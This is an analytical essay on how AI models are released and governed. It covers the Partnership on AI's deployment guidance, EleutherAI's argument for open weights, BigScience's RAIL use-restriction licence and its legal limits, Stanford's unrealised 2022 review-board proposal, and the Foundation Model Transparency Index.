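According to Srikumar and colleagues, most conferences and journals still had no ethics review by December 2022, including leading computer-vision conferences, whose research is closer to uses such as surveillance than much of the work at NeurIPS. Several of the eleven authors had worked on the white paper, including Rosie Campbell, who had led the project and since moved to OpenAI.

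They made three proposals:

- Organisers should state what their reviews are meant to achieve, survey authors and reviewers, and publish the findings.
- More fields should experiment with ethics review, perhaps making it voluntary for authors at first.
- Organisers, funders, researchers and outside critics should meet regularly to compare experiences and develop common norms.

Srikumar and colleagues suggested, as a first measure of success, checking whether researchers had become more explicit about the disadvantages of their work. This would be fairly easy to measure, but researchers could score better on it without changing their research. Srikumar and colleagues also thought voluntary review would give people time to learn and reduce the incentive to game the process. But the researchers least interested in social consequences could decline to take part.

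### From publishing research to deploying models

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, the Partnership on AI (2023) released voluntary draft guidance on deploying foundation models, a subject it had set aside two years earlier. It had consulted people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and it invited public comments until January 2024.

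Developers using the Partnership on AI's website, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, select one of three model types, from narrow tools to "frontier" models that significantly advance the state of the art. They then select one of four kinds of release: open, restricted through an API or similar service, closed, or for research. The website returns a list of practices for that combination. A major update, such as adding video to a text model, is a reason to repeat the process.

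Boucher, a blogger, tried combining a frontier model with open release. The resulting advice was to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access before considering releasing the model openly.

The Partnership on AI substantially revised its guidance in response to public comments. According to its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, respondents had pointed out that responsibility for safety extends beyond the original developer once others can adapt a model. The *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) therefore also covers companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, with particular attention to open models.

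For frontier models offered through an API, the suggested minimum in 2024 went well beyond the white paper:

- Before research begins, the developer describes its planned training data and safety tests in a document called a "pre-systems card".
- Before deployment, outside researchers test the model, with enough access and time to do so properly.
- The developer tries the model in limited settings before considering full deployment.
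- At release, it publishes information such as the model's size and the computing used, unless disclosure would be too dangerous.
- After release, it monitors the model and has criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it.

The 2021 ideas of early review, staged release and reporting computing power reappear here, applied to products. Beyond the minimum, the Partnership also recommended that developers write a "safety case" explaining why a model is safe enough to develop. Developers still classify their own models and decide which practices to follow. The Partnership acknowledged that independent auditing remained unsolved.

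It is unclear how much developers have used the guidance. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* reports in its ten-year timeline that 16 organisations described how they had adopted the Partnership's separate framework for synthetic media, but it names no adopters of the deployment guidance. The newest item in the project's list of publications, the Partnership's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, dates from November 2024. The Partnership intended the guidance to evolve with the technology, but in July 2026 its website still gave GPT-4 and Google's Bard as examples of current models.

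## EleutherAI and BigScience: the case for open release, and rules written into a licence

The Partnership on AI treated restricted access as a reasonable precaution for risky research. EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, thought withholding a language model of that size did more harm than good. BigScience also wanted outsiders to have its model's weights, but tried to forbid harmful uses through a licence.

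### EleutherAI's argument for release

In a 2021 statement, EleutherAI argued that some important safety research requires access to the weights of large models. Researchers cannot study a model's internal workings from its answers alone, and some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in large models. EleutherAI thought the first AI able to transform society might be little more than a larger GPT-3. Since GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, researchers could prepare for such an AI by studying models of GPT-3's size.

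Researchers clearly need a model's weights to study its internal mechanisms, but a developer can give them the weights without releasing them to everyone, as Meta did with OPT-175B. GPT-3's record was also weaker evidence than EleutherAI suggested, because OpenAI had been monitoring its users, and the absence of a catastrophe is not much of a guide to smaller harms such as fraud. EleutherAI accepted that size mattered. It would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI's statement set no limit between the two sizes.

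EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage of releasing GPT-3 when it published the paper. The paper showed that a fairly simple design worked if it was large enough, so anyone with enough money could build a similar model. As evidence, EleutherAI named six other large models, including PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0 from China. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. It offered no calculation for either estimate.

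*Publication decisions for large language models*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% range of one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). It also estimates that the lack of large datasets, and of code to prepare them, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks. These are one person's rough estimates, but they support the view that secrecy barely slows a rich company.

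There is less support for EleutherAI's remark that if volunteers could build such a model, just about anyone could. The volunteers spent months assembling the Pile, their training data. The day after they published it, according to EleutherAI's *Year One*, they announced a collaboration with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. Even so, their largest model had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Outsiders could not ask Meta for the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 until nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper. Until then, anyone who could not afford to train one, including researchers and scammers, had to use an API or a smaller model.

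In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy predicted that convincing digital content would become cheaper whether or not the group released a model. He thought EleutherAI's biggest influence would be to give academics and other people with few resources a chance to study the technology. His colleague Stella Biderman later told US senators that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the model's limitations and biases. When a model's weights are free, a university with suitable machines can run as many tests as it likes without paying OpenAI for each one, though it still has to cover the cost of running the model.

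EleutherAI also accused large companies of something close to security theatre. It argued that putting a model behind a paid API required little of them and let them claim to have contributed to safety, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms remained a more serious threat. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked pictures by banning Photoshop. The Gradient had already questioned that comparison in its 2019 essay on GPT-2, because a forger using Photoshop had to work on each picture, whereas one person with a language model could produce thousands of different messages. Open weights also allow uses the developer would never have approved, such as GPT-4chan, which its creator built on an EleutherAI model in 2022.

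### BigScience's charter and licence

BigScience wanted people to be able to examine its multilingual model, BLOOM, wherever they lived or worked. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) lists inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility among the project's values, which BigScience set out in an ethical charter. The charter provided no remedy against misuse, and BigScience (2022) wrote that it did not aim to impose its values on users. But it also promised "tangible steps" against inappropriate uses, and the main one was the licence.

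BigScience first considered forbidding commercial use. According to Jernite and colleagues, its members could not agree on what counted as commercial, and found that this often mattered less to the risk of harm than other aspects of how a model was used. Such a ban would stop a company from selling a harmless translation service but not a volunteer from running a harassment campaign. The project restricted particular uses instead.

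The method of writing rules into a model's licence came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020). Under a behavioural-use licence, people may copy and change the model only if they agree not to use it in certain ways. Contractor and colleagues argued that ethical guidelines depended on developers' goodwill and that legislation took years, whereas a developer could attach conditions to a model immediately. One of them, Brent Hecht, was also the first author of the 2018 proposal behind the NeurIPS impact statements.

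Contractor and colleagues showed how a developer could base licence conditions on a model's known weaknesses. For example, the developer of a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States could forbid its use anywhere else. They warned against vague conditions, such as a well-known software licence's requirement that users do "Good, not Evil", because most people can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. Their sample licence allowed a developer to respond to a breach by ending the licence, demanding the destruction of all copies and publicising the violation for a year.

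BigScience wrote its licence with the RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* calls it the first open licence specifically for a machine-learning model. The full text, dated May 19, 2022, is in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022). It applies to BLOOM's weights but not to the training data, and BigScience released the accompanying code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Users may do almost anything with the model, including sell it, apart from 13 forbidden uses:

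| Area | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Deception | Spreading false information in order to harm others; impersonation; publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it |
| Harm to individuals | Exploiting minors; harassment or defamation; exposing harmful personal information; manipulating vulnerable groups |
| Unfair decisions | Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights; discrimination based on protected characteristics; discrimination or harm based on behaviour or personality |
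| Medicine | Giving medical advice or interpreting results |
| Law and government | Breaking any law; generating information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum |

Jernite and colleagues drew the licence's prohibitions partly from the draft EU AI Act and from the model card, a document describing BLOOM's abilities and limits. Some prohibitions depend on the user's purpose, so someone who spreads falsehoods carelessly does not break the rule on false information. Others cover a whole field. For example, a hospital may not use BLOOM to interpret test results, even if a doctor checks every one.

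Broad rules can also restrict legitimate research. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher objected to the rule on disclosing machine-written text. The researcher worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking prose, and labelling every text would defeat the purpose.

### How the restrictions reach modified versions

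Suppose a company turns BLOOM into a customer-service chatbot and sells it to a shop. The restrictions pass along as follows:

1. The company downloads BLOOM and accepts the list of forbidden uses.
2. It fine-tunes the model. The result is a "derivative" under the licence, so the same list applies. A new model that the company trained to imitate BLOOM's answers would also be a derivative, even if it contained none of BLOOM's weights.
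3. The company sells the chatbot, either as a file or through an API. It must put the restrictions into its own contract as "an enforceable provision", notify the shop and supply a copy of BigScience's licence. It may otherwise set its own terms.
4. If the shop passes the chatbot on, it must do the same for the next user.

BigScience's licence resembles "copyleft" software licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the original terms. But BigScience requires people to pass on only the restrictions, so a company can keep its improved weights private. If someone leaves the restrictions out, later users don't receive them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists this omission among the licence conflicts between models and their derivatives.

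### Who could sue whom

Contractor and colleagues identify breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property, such as copyright, as two possible legal grounds, but it is less clear who could use them. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's analysis of the general-purpose version of BigScience's licence, Mitchell (2023) imagines a company improving a BigScience model and someone using the company's version to harass people online. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the general-purpose licence as almost the same as BLOOM's, so the problems apply to both.

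| Who sues | Whom | Possible ground | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | The harasser | Copyright infringement | Copyright may not protect weights |
| BigScience | The company | Breach of contract | The company must include the restrictions, but may not have to enforce them |
| The company | The harasser | Breach of the company's own contract | The harasser must have agreed to it |
| The victim | The harasser | A contract intended to benefit victims | The licence does not give victims this right expressly |

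Mitchell thought a stronger licence could settle these doubts by requiring companies to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and by letting victims sue. BigScience itself was also unlikely to sue, because the licensor was "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration that was winding down by the time it released BLOOM.

If courts upheld the licence, it would bind companies that adapt BLOOM, since BigScience could make them pay damages for violating it. It would not constrain BigScience's own decision to release the model, or another developer's decision to release a model it had trained from scratch.

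### Objections and replies

The licensor may never learn of a breach. Contractor and colleagues suggested requiring annual audits or regular reports from users, but BigScience's licence requires neither. It does reserve BigScience's right to restrict misuse remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but neither provision helps much against someone running a downloaded copy on a private computer. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that terms are easier to enforce through an API.

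The legal basis is also uncertain. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably not subject to copyright, partly because courts could regard them as purely functional. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. BigScience's claim over models that merely imitate BLOOM looks especially weak, because someone could train one on BLOOM's published answers without accepting the licence.

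Supporters reply that a licence can deter people without a court case. Corporate lawyers review software terms before their companies use the software, and Contractor and colleagues expected companies to obey the restrictions to avoid expensive litigation. Mitchell agreed that a credible threat can work well, at least against people whom a licensor can find and who have something to lose. A licensor may be unable to find an anonymous harasser, who may also have nothing to lose. For developers without money for lawyers, Contractor and colleagues proposed finding lawyers who would work for free and publishing lists of violations. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that RAILs can express ethical commitments but also need broader oversight.

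Use restrictions also conflict with the usual meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans medical advice fails it. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists BLOOM's as "Proprietary Free". Developers also cannot add use restrictions to code that carries GPL version 3, a popular copyleft licence. Supporters of RAILs use "open" more loosely. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a later licence in the same family, defines it as free access, reuse and redistribution. Supporters also argue that some developers would publish nothing without use restrictions.

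### Stable Diffusion, enforcement and use restrictions in 2026

In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion under a similar licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of these, 1% had RAILs in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Text-to-image models were the largest group. Many of them were probably adaptations of Stable Diffusion, which had to carry its restrictions, so the figures likely overstate how many developers chose a RAIL independently. RAILs ranked fourth among licence types by downloads.

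McDuff and colleagues, several of whom had helped create such licences, worried that the growing variety would confuse users. They compared seven licences and found 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some covered military use. They proposed an online tool that would let developers choose from standard clauses.

Many people used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which gave developers an obvious reason to enforce a licence. But Henderson and Lemley found that by late 2024 no model developer had sought damages or a court order over a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. The San Francisco City Attorney used California law to sue the owners of websites that misused open models in this way.

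No court appears to have ruled on a RAIL since then, but Meta has threatened action under a different licence. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which is based on a Reddit post, reports that a software project removed its modified versions of Meta's Llama models after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. The project's compliance supports Mitchell's point about deterrence but did not test whether the terms were enforceable.

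By 2026, most leading open models came without such restrictions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that January. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, and only 21.2% had a use policy in their licence or documentation. These policies include RAILs, Meta's Llama licences and Google's policy for Gemma. The figures do not show that RAILs had declined since 2024, because McDuff and colleagues counted all licensed models, not only the most popular.

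The counts also leave out some restrictions that users may never see. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and most carried the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba had published a usage policy for them but did not mention it in the models' documentation or licences. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone, because US courts are sceptical of terms that users were not clearly told about.

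The Swiss developers of Apertus try to solve the notice problem by recording each user's agreement to a use policy before download, as *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes. But they also license the weights under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without restricting use. By Chae and colleagues' reasoning, the licence could override the policy, and someone who got a copy from another user would never have agreed to the policy.

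## Stanford's 2022 proposal for a foundation models review board

By May 2022, release policies ranged from publishing model weights openly, as EleutherAI did, to publishing only papers, as Google did, and each developer had chosen its policy alone. On May 17, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel, and Rob Reich proposed a review board of developers and outsiders that would consider requests for access to models. Liang directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where Bommasani was a student, and Creel and Reich were philosophers.

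Stanford's proposed review board would consider requests from researchers who wanted to study a foundation model that its developer had not opened to everyone. Its purpose was to give more of them access. The board would have no say over products or whether new models launched, and developers could overrule it.

### Why developers should not decide alone

Liang and colleagues gave two reasons for their proposal. First, one developer could cause serious harm by releasing a dangerous model, however careful the others were. Liang's group accepted that the models of 2022 might not be risky enough to justify much restriction, but thought the field was moving too fast for anyone to know what later models would do. Second, developers wasted effort by working separately. If one company told others that its model gave dangerous medical advice, they could look for the same fault before their own users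 were harmed. Companies had commercial reasons to hurry and to spend too little on safety, as Askell and colleagues had argued in 2019, and Liang's group thought more collaboration and openness would help.

The proposed board could help developers share what they have learned, since they can do that simply by talking to one another. It could not stop a reckless release, because it would have no power over developers.

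In a 2022 CS224U podcast interview with his Stanford colleague Christopher Potts, Liang said the problem was less any individual decision than "the lack of legitimacy" when each organisation decided by itself. He compared release with climate policy, because one party's choice affects everybody. The comparison may understate the difficulty. If one country ignores a climate agreement, other countries' cuts still reduce total emissions, but once one developer has published a model's weights, other developers achieve much less by withholding similar models.

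Liang and colleagues also objected to the common use of "democratisation" in AI to mean giving everyone access. They used it to mean that a community decides together through fair procedures, which might lead to more access or less. They wanted a process that would still work if models became unrecognisable within five years, or if a company that behaved responsibly in 2022 later stopped doing so. They did not propose a release policy or expect everyone to agree on one.

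### What, to whom, when and how

Liang and colleagues thought people argued too much about whether a model should be open or closed. They divided release into four questions.

A developer has to decide which assets to release. Direct assets let outsiders use an existing model, while indirect assets help them build one. The right choice depends on the research. A researcher can test a model for bias through an API, but needs the weights to invent a new fine-tuning method, and data and many processors to compare ways of training. The Stanford proposal describes computing time as essential for any fundamental improvement to foundation models.

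The developer also has to decide who gets these assets. Liang and colleagues described three rings of recipients: an inner ring of colleagues the developer knows and trusts, a middle ring of people who apply through a public call and are approved, and an outer ring of the general public. With each wider ring, the developer hears from a greater variety of people but knows less about their intentions. The board was meant for the middle ring, to which Meta had released the weights of OPT-175B.

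Liang and colleagues favoured releasing models in stages, with each stage offering more assets or admitting more people. OpenAI had done both with GPT-2. Liang and colleagues also wanted a developer to meet conditions before moving to the next stage. Before opening a model to the public, for example, it should allow time for analysis and show that the model passes a safety standard. It should also consider outside circumstances, such as which similar models already exist. They did not say how long the wait should be, what the standard should contain or who would check it. OpenAI had set its own condition for ending the waiting list for its API, and judged for itself when it had met it.

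Liang and colleagues also addressed how to release a model, borrowing from software maintenance. They thought a developer remained responsible for a model after releasing it. Users should have a public way to report failures and biases, as programmers report bugs, and the developer should warn them before changing or retiring a model. This warning matters to a researcher halfway through an experiment that uses an API, because results from the old model and its replacement may not be comparable. A developer that publishes weights can announce a fault but cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

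### How the board would work

The board's procedure had five steps:

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, describing the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal, discusses it with the researcher if necessary, and recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it.
4. The developer makes the final decision.
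5. If the developer approves the proposal, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

Liang and colleagues modelled the call for proposals on Microsoft's programme for academics who wanted to use its Turing models. To keep the work light, they suggested that proposals be two or three pages long. Researchers would explain the study's goals and what it might teach, and specify the type of access and amount of computing needed. An ethics statement would describe how the research could cause harm and how the researchers would limit it. Preliminary results from a smaller model would strengthen the case. Researchers would also have to mention related proposals, so that reviewers at different developers could coordinate.

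The board's chairs would assign at least three reviewers to each proposal, one of them from the developer. The reviewers would judge its scientific merit, its importance and the quality of the ethics statement, perhaps giving priority to research on safety and bias. They could ask the researcher questions and negotiate a different form of access. The chairs would then summarize the reviews in a recommendation. The wider community would be able to see if the developer departed from it.

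Liang and colleagues wanted the board's members to understand both the technology and its social effects, and to come from universities, companies, civil society and a range of demographic groups. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. They called for a "pragmatic balance" without proposing a number of seats, a method of appointment or a limit on the developers' share. The Partnership on AI, by comparison, had fixed equal numbers of board seats for companies and non-profits.

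Developers would gain advice, help from outside researchers and relief from sole responsibility for their release standards. Researchers would gain a single way to get access to several companies' models, and advice on using them responsibly. Liang and colleagues wrote that board members would need strong incentives too, but did not name any or say who would pay for the board.

The Stanford group expected the board to work in public unless it had compelling reasons for secrecy. But they let the board decide whether to publish proposals and reviews, and whether researchers and reviewers should know one another's names.

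### A request for weights, from call to decision

Suppose a company sells access to a language model through an API and keeps the weights private. A university researcher wants to know how much personal information the model memorised from its training data. She can prompt it and see whether it repeats anyone's home address. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the model memorised no addresses or her prompts failed to draw them out. With the weights, she could calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular address and test ways of removing it from the model.

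The company publishes a call for research on privacy and bias. The researcher submits a three-page proposal describing her method and a trial on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, whose public training data let her check which addresses the model had seen. She asks for the company's weights and 500 hours on its processors. In her ethics statement, she admits that she may uncover the details of real people, and promises to encrypt them, delete them after the study and publish only totals. She adds that she has sent a similar proposal to a second company.

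The chairs assign the proposal to an engineer from the company, a professor of machine learning and a lawyer from a privacy charity. The professor asks whether an API that reported probabilities would be enough. The applicant replies that it would be enough to measure memorisation, but she needs to change the weights for her experiments on forgetting. The engineer worries that a downloaded copy could leak. After some negotiation, the applicant agrees to work with the weights on the company's servers, and the chairs recommend approval.

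The company now decides whether to grant the request. If it agrees, it opens an account for her, and she can later report the addresses she finds so that the company can try to remove them. It could also defer the request until it has finished its own privacy tests, or refuse it, perhaps because its lawyers fear what she might find. If it refused, outsiders would learn that it had gone against the board's advice, but she would still have no weights. Liang and colleagues proposed no right of appeal and did not require the company to give reasons. They also did not say whether a company could inspect a researcher's paper before publication or end her access after an embarrassing result.

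If the company approves, reviewers can point to this compromise when another researcher asks for weights to study memorised medical records. After several similar cases, people may come to expect that privacy researchers get weights, but only on the developer's servers. Liang and colleagues thought norms would develop this way, and considered it easier to judge one researcher's plan for one model than to agree on general principles first.

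### Developers that never ask

Suppose a volunteer group trains a similar model and posts the weights online. Because anyone can download the model, the group publishes no call for proposals, researchers have no reason to write any, and the board never sees the case. The privacy researcher can start work that evening, and so can someone who wants to collect addresses for fraud. Even if every board member considers the release reckless, the five steps include no point at which they could say so.

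The framework covers such a group in principle, because under its conditions a model should pass a safety standard before public release. But Liang and colleagues gave nobody the job of applying these conditions. The board could offer developers general advice about release. The group might therefore ask for its opinion beforehand, but would have little reason to, because it does not need help choosing among applicants and asking would delay the release and invite criticism.

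The board would also have had no role in a company's product launch, because Liang and colleagues excluded deployment, whether to test users or to paying customers. A company could refuse the privacy researcher's request against the board's advice and, the same day, put the model into an app used by millions without consulting the board.

The board therefore suited developers who were willing to share a model with some outsiders but not all. In May 2022 these included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and DeepMind could have used the board to open their largest models to a few researchers, which would have helped research substantially.

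### Control, workload and legitimacy

An obvious criticism is that the developer keeps control of the decision. Liang and colleagues answered that reviewers might raise facts the developer had missed, and expected this to reverse its initial decision in some cases. They also relied on publicity when a developer ignored the board. This could embarrass a company that had joined, but one that expected to refuse many requests could avoid embarrassment by never publishing a call. The board's advice would not have been binding, because it could not fine a developer or withhold money.

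A stronger board was hard to design because the companies owned the models and no law required them to share. If the board had demanded a veto, developers might have declined to take part. The value of the weaker version depends on why companies usually refused access. A board could help if the reason was caution or a lack of staff, but it could do little if they were protecting commercial secrets.

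In their 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that norms would have to become part of funding, model repositories, release practices, conference submissions and grant requirements. They also suggested that universities set up ethics review boards and lead by example. The precedents that Liang and colleagues cited for their board included peer review, grant review, the NeurIPS ethics reviews and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which examines the social risks of research proposals. Conferences can refuse papers and funders can refuse grants, but Liang and colleagues did not connect the board's advice to either decision.

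The workload could also have been heavy. More than 4,500 people and institutions asked Meta for the largest version of OPT in less than three months. If only one in ten had written a proposal, and three reviewers had read each one, the board would have needed about 1,350 reviews for OPT alone. Liang and colleagues hoped to limit the burden by keeping proposals short, borrowing methods from conferences and starting small. A small board can review carefully, but it would take a long time to make enough decisions for norms to develop. Its reviewers might also have disagreed as often as the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS did.

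Norms would also spread only if people could read the board's decisions. A company might reasonably ask the board to keep a proposal confidential because it revealed how a model worked, and a researcher might reasonably ask the same to keep rivals from seeing an unpublished idea. But if the board granted many of these requests, outsiders would know that it had approved a project but not why, and later reviewers would have little to follow.

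Independence from the companies was another difficulty. In the CS224U Podcast interview, Potts worried that academics like himself received money from large technology companies and trained students who went to work for them. Liang agreed that this was a hard question. He said his centre was independent but preferred to be constructive. If it found a serious fault in a model, it would tell the company first and go public if the company failed to fix it, as security researchers do. He also admitted that companies knew far more than outsiders about the harm their models were causing. That knowledge is a good reason to include them on a board, but it would also give their representatives an advantage in discussions of risk.

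### No record that the board met

There appears to be no public record of the board appointing members, receiving a proposal or holding a meeting. Private talks may have taken place, but the board was supposed to create norms through visible decisions, and it seems to have made none.

The main developers knew of the idea, as the 23 people thanked for comments on the Stanford post included Jeff Dean of Google, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Susan Zhang of Meta. Six weeks later, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), an article about one of its centres. The article mentioned the proposal but contained no plan to set up the board, and described the centre's current focus as benchmarking, which means testing models on standard tasks to compare them. Liang hoped the centre would help shape norms, but thought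 such a large task needed "much more decentralized" governance than Stanford alone could provide.

In February 2023, Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face and had commented on the post, wrote that there was "no standards body or default convener" for discussions of safe release. Solaiman credited both the Partnership on AI and the Stanford authors with making space for them. The Stanford proposal had gone further by calling for a decision-making process, and Solaiman's remarks suggest that nobody had yet set one up.

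Solaiman also arranged the options for release differently. Where Liang and colleagues had asked four separate questions, Solaiman placed systems on a single scale with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the system |
| Staged | Access that widens over time |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app |
| API | Use through their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning |
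| Downloadable | The model, but not all of its components, such as training data |
| Fully open | The model and all its components |

A single scale makes it easy to compare systems and follow trends, but it leaves out some distinctions that the Stanford framework makes. For example, a developer can offer a downloadable model to everyone or only to approved people. Solaiman therefore treated "gating", or limiting access to selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads. Solaiman also warned that the organisation choosing the recipients keeps a great deal of power. The warning applies to the Stanford board too, because the developer would have made the final decision on every proposal.

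Standards bodies were slow to fill the gap. In November 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* called for standards on whether and how to share such models. It noted that the US standards agency NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEC had published AI standards, but apparently none specifically on openly releasing foundation models. The Frontier Model Forum, a new industry group, might contribute expertise, but its members had generally not released their most advanced models openly.

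Researchers debating model release continued to cite the Stanford post. Examples include *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), which is about outside scrutiny of advanced models, and *Beyond Release* (2025), which is about the practical side of access. These citations are not evidence that anyone adopted the proposed board.

### From a review board to evidence and scores

Over the next year, Liang and Bommasani turned to whether governments should restrict open models. Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes a workshop that Stanford and Princeton held on the subject with people from industry, universities and government. That December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that policymakers should look at marginal risk, which is the additional risk from an open model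 compared with closed models or older technology, such as search engines. If a criminal can already write a convincing fraudulent email with a closed model, an open model adds only the harm that the closed one would have prevented.

They found little evidence of marginal risk for most of the dangers discussed. They thought people who spread disinformation had more trouble reaching an audience than writing the text. Instructions related to biological weapons were available elsewhere, and anyone following them would still need a laboratory and considerable skill. Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults were an exception, because open image generators were already causing documented harm. But these generators needed far less computing power than the largest language models, so a licensing scheme for the most expensive models would have missed them.

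Bommasani and colleagues stressed that limited evidence did not mean there was no risk. They also cited benefits of open models, including more competition and closer outside scrutiny, and warned that some proposed laws would hurt open developers most. For example, developers cannot prevent strangers from modifying their published weights, so a law that made developers liable for everything those strangers produced might stop them from publishing at all.

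The 2022 Stanford post treated uncertainty about future models as a reason for caution, while the 2023 brief called for evidence of additional harm before governments imposed restrictions. These positions are compatible because the post concerned voluntary cooperation and the brief concerned legislation. Only two of the four people who wrote the post worked on the brief. But evidence about 2023 models is of little use for judging later ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2025 several companies were reporting that they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release.

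Liang and Bommasani also worked on this index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. It began in October 2023 and awards one point for each of 100 items, such as the size of the training data or the terms of use. Two researchers score each item separately and settle any disagreement. Companies can then reply with corrections or new information. In 2025 these exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points.

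The index has an advantage over the proposed board because its researchers can score companies without their cooperation. In 2025 they did so for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic and xAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to prepare reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, neither took part nor received a score.

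The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports. These changes are only a rough guide to companies' behaviour, because in 2025 the researchers kept just nine of the 100 items unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Some companies, though, clearly disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

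Several items in the index correspond to the questions that the Stanford authors had asked in 2022:

| Question in 2022 | Item in the 2025 index | Companies that earned the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Publishes the model's weights | 5 |
| To whom? | Discloses how outside researchers can get free credits | 5 |
| To whom? | Discloses whether it gives special access to some users | 2 |
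| When? | Discloses the stages of release | 7 |
| How? | Publishes a log of changes to the model | 13 |

A company can score well on release stages by describing them clearly, even if the stages are too short to reveal any problems. It can also earn credit for explaining a restrictive policy. Still, the index has had some effect. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, much of it in reports they wrote for the index. Wan and colleagues concluded from the wide spread of scores in 2025 that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company cared about it, rather than on industry-wide pressure.

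Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced a board of five members, who advise on how to measure transparency and present the results. Unlike the review board proposed in 2022, this board does not consider requests for access to models.

Reich, meanwhile, moved towards legislation. In a September 2026 report listed on Stanford HAI's page for *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, he and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, advised California on implementing its transparency law for advanced AI.

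### How researchers get access in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in 2026 can download far better models than they could in 2022. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best models with open weights were on average about four months behind the best closed ones in September. The privacy researcher could therefore run her experiments on a strong model without anyone's permission. However, she would have trouble confirming the results, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data. If she found an address in the model's answers, she might be unable to check whether it came from a real document.

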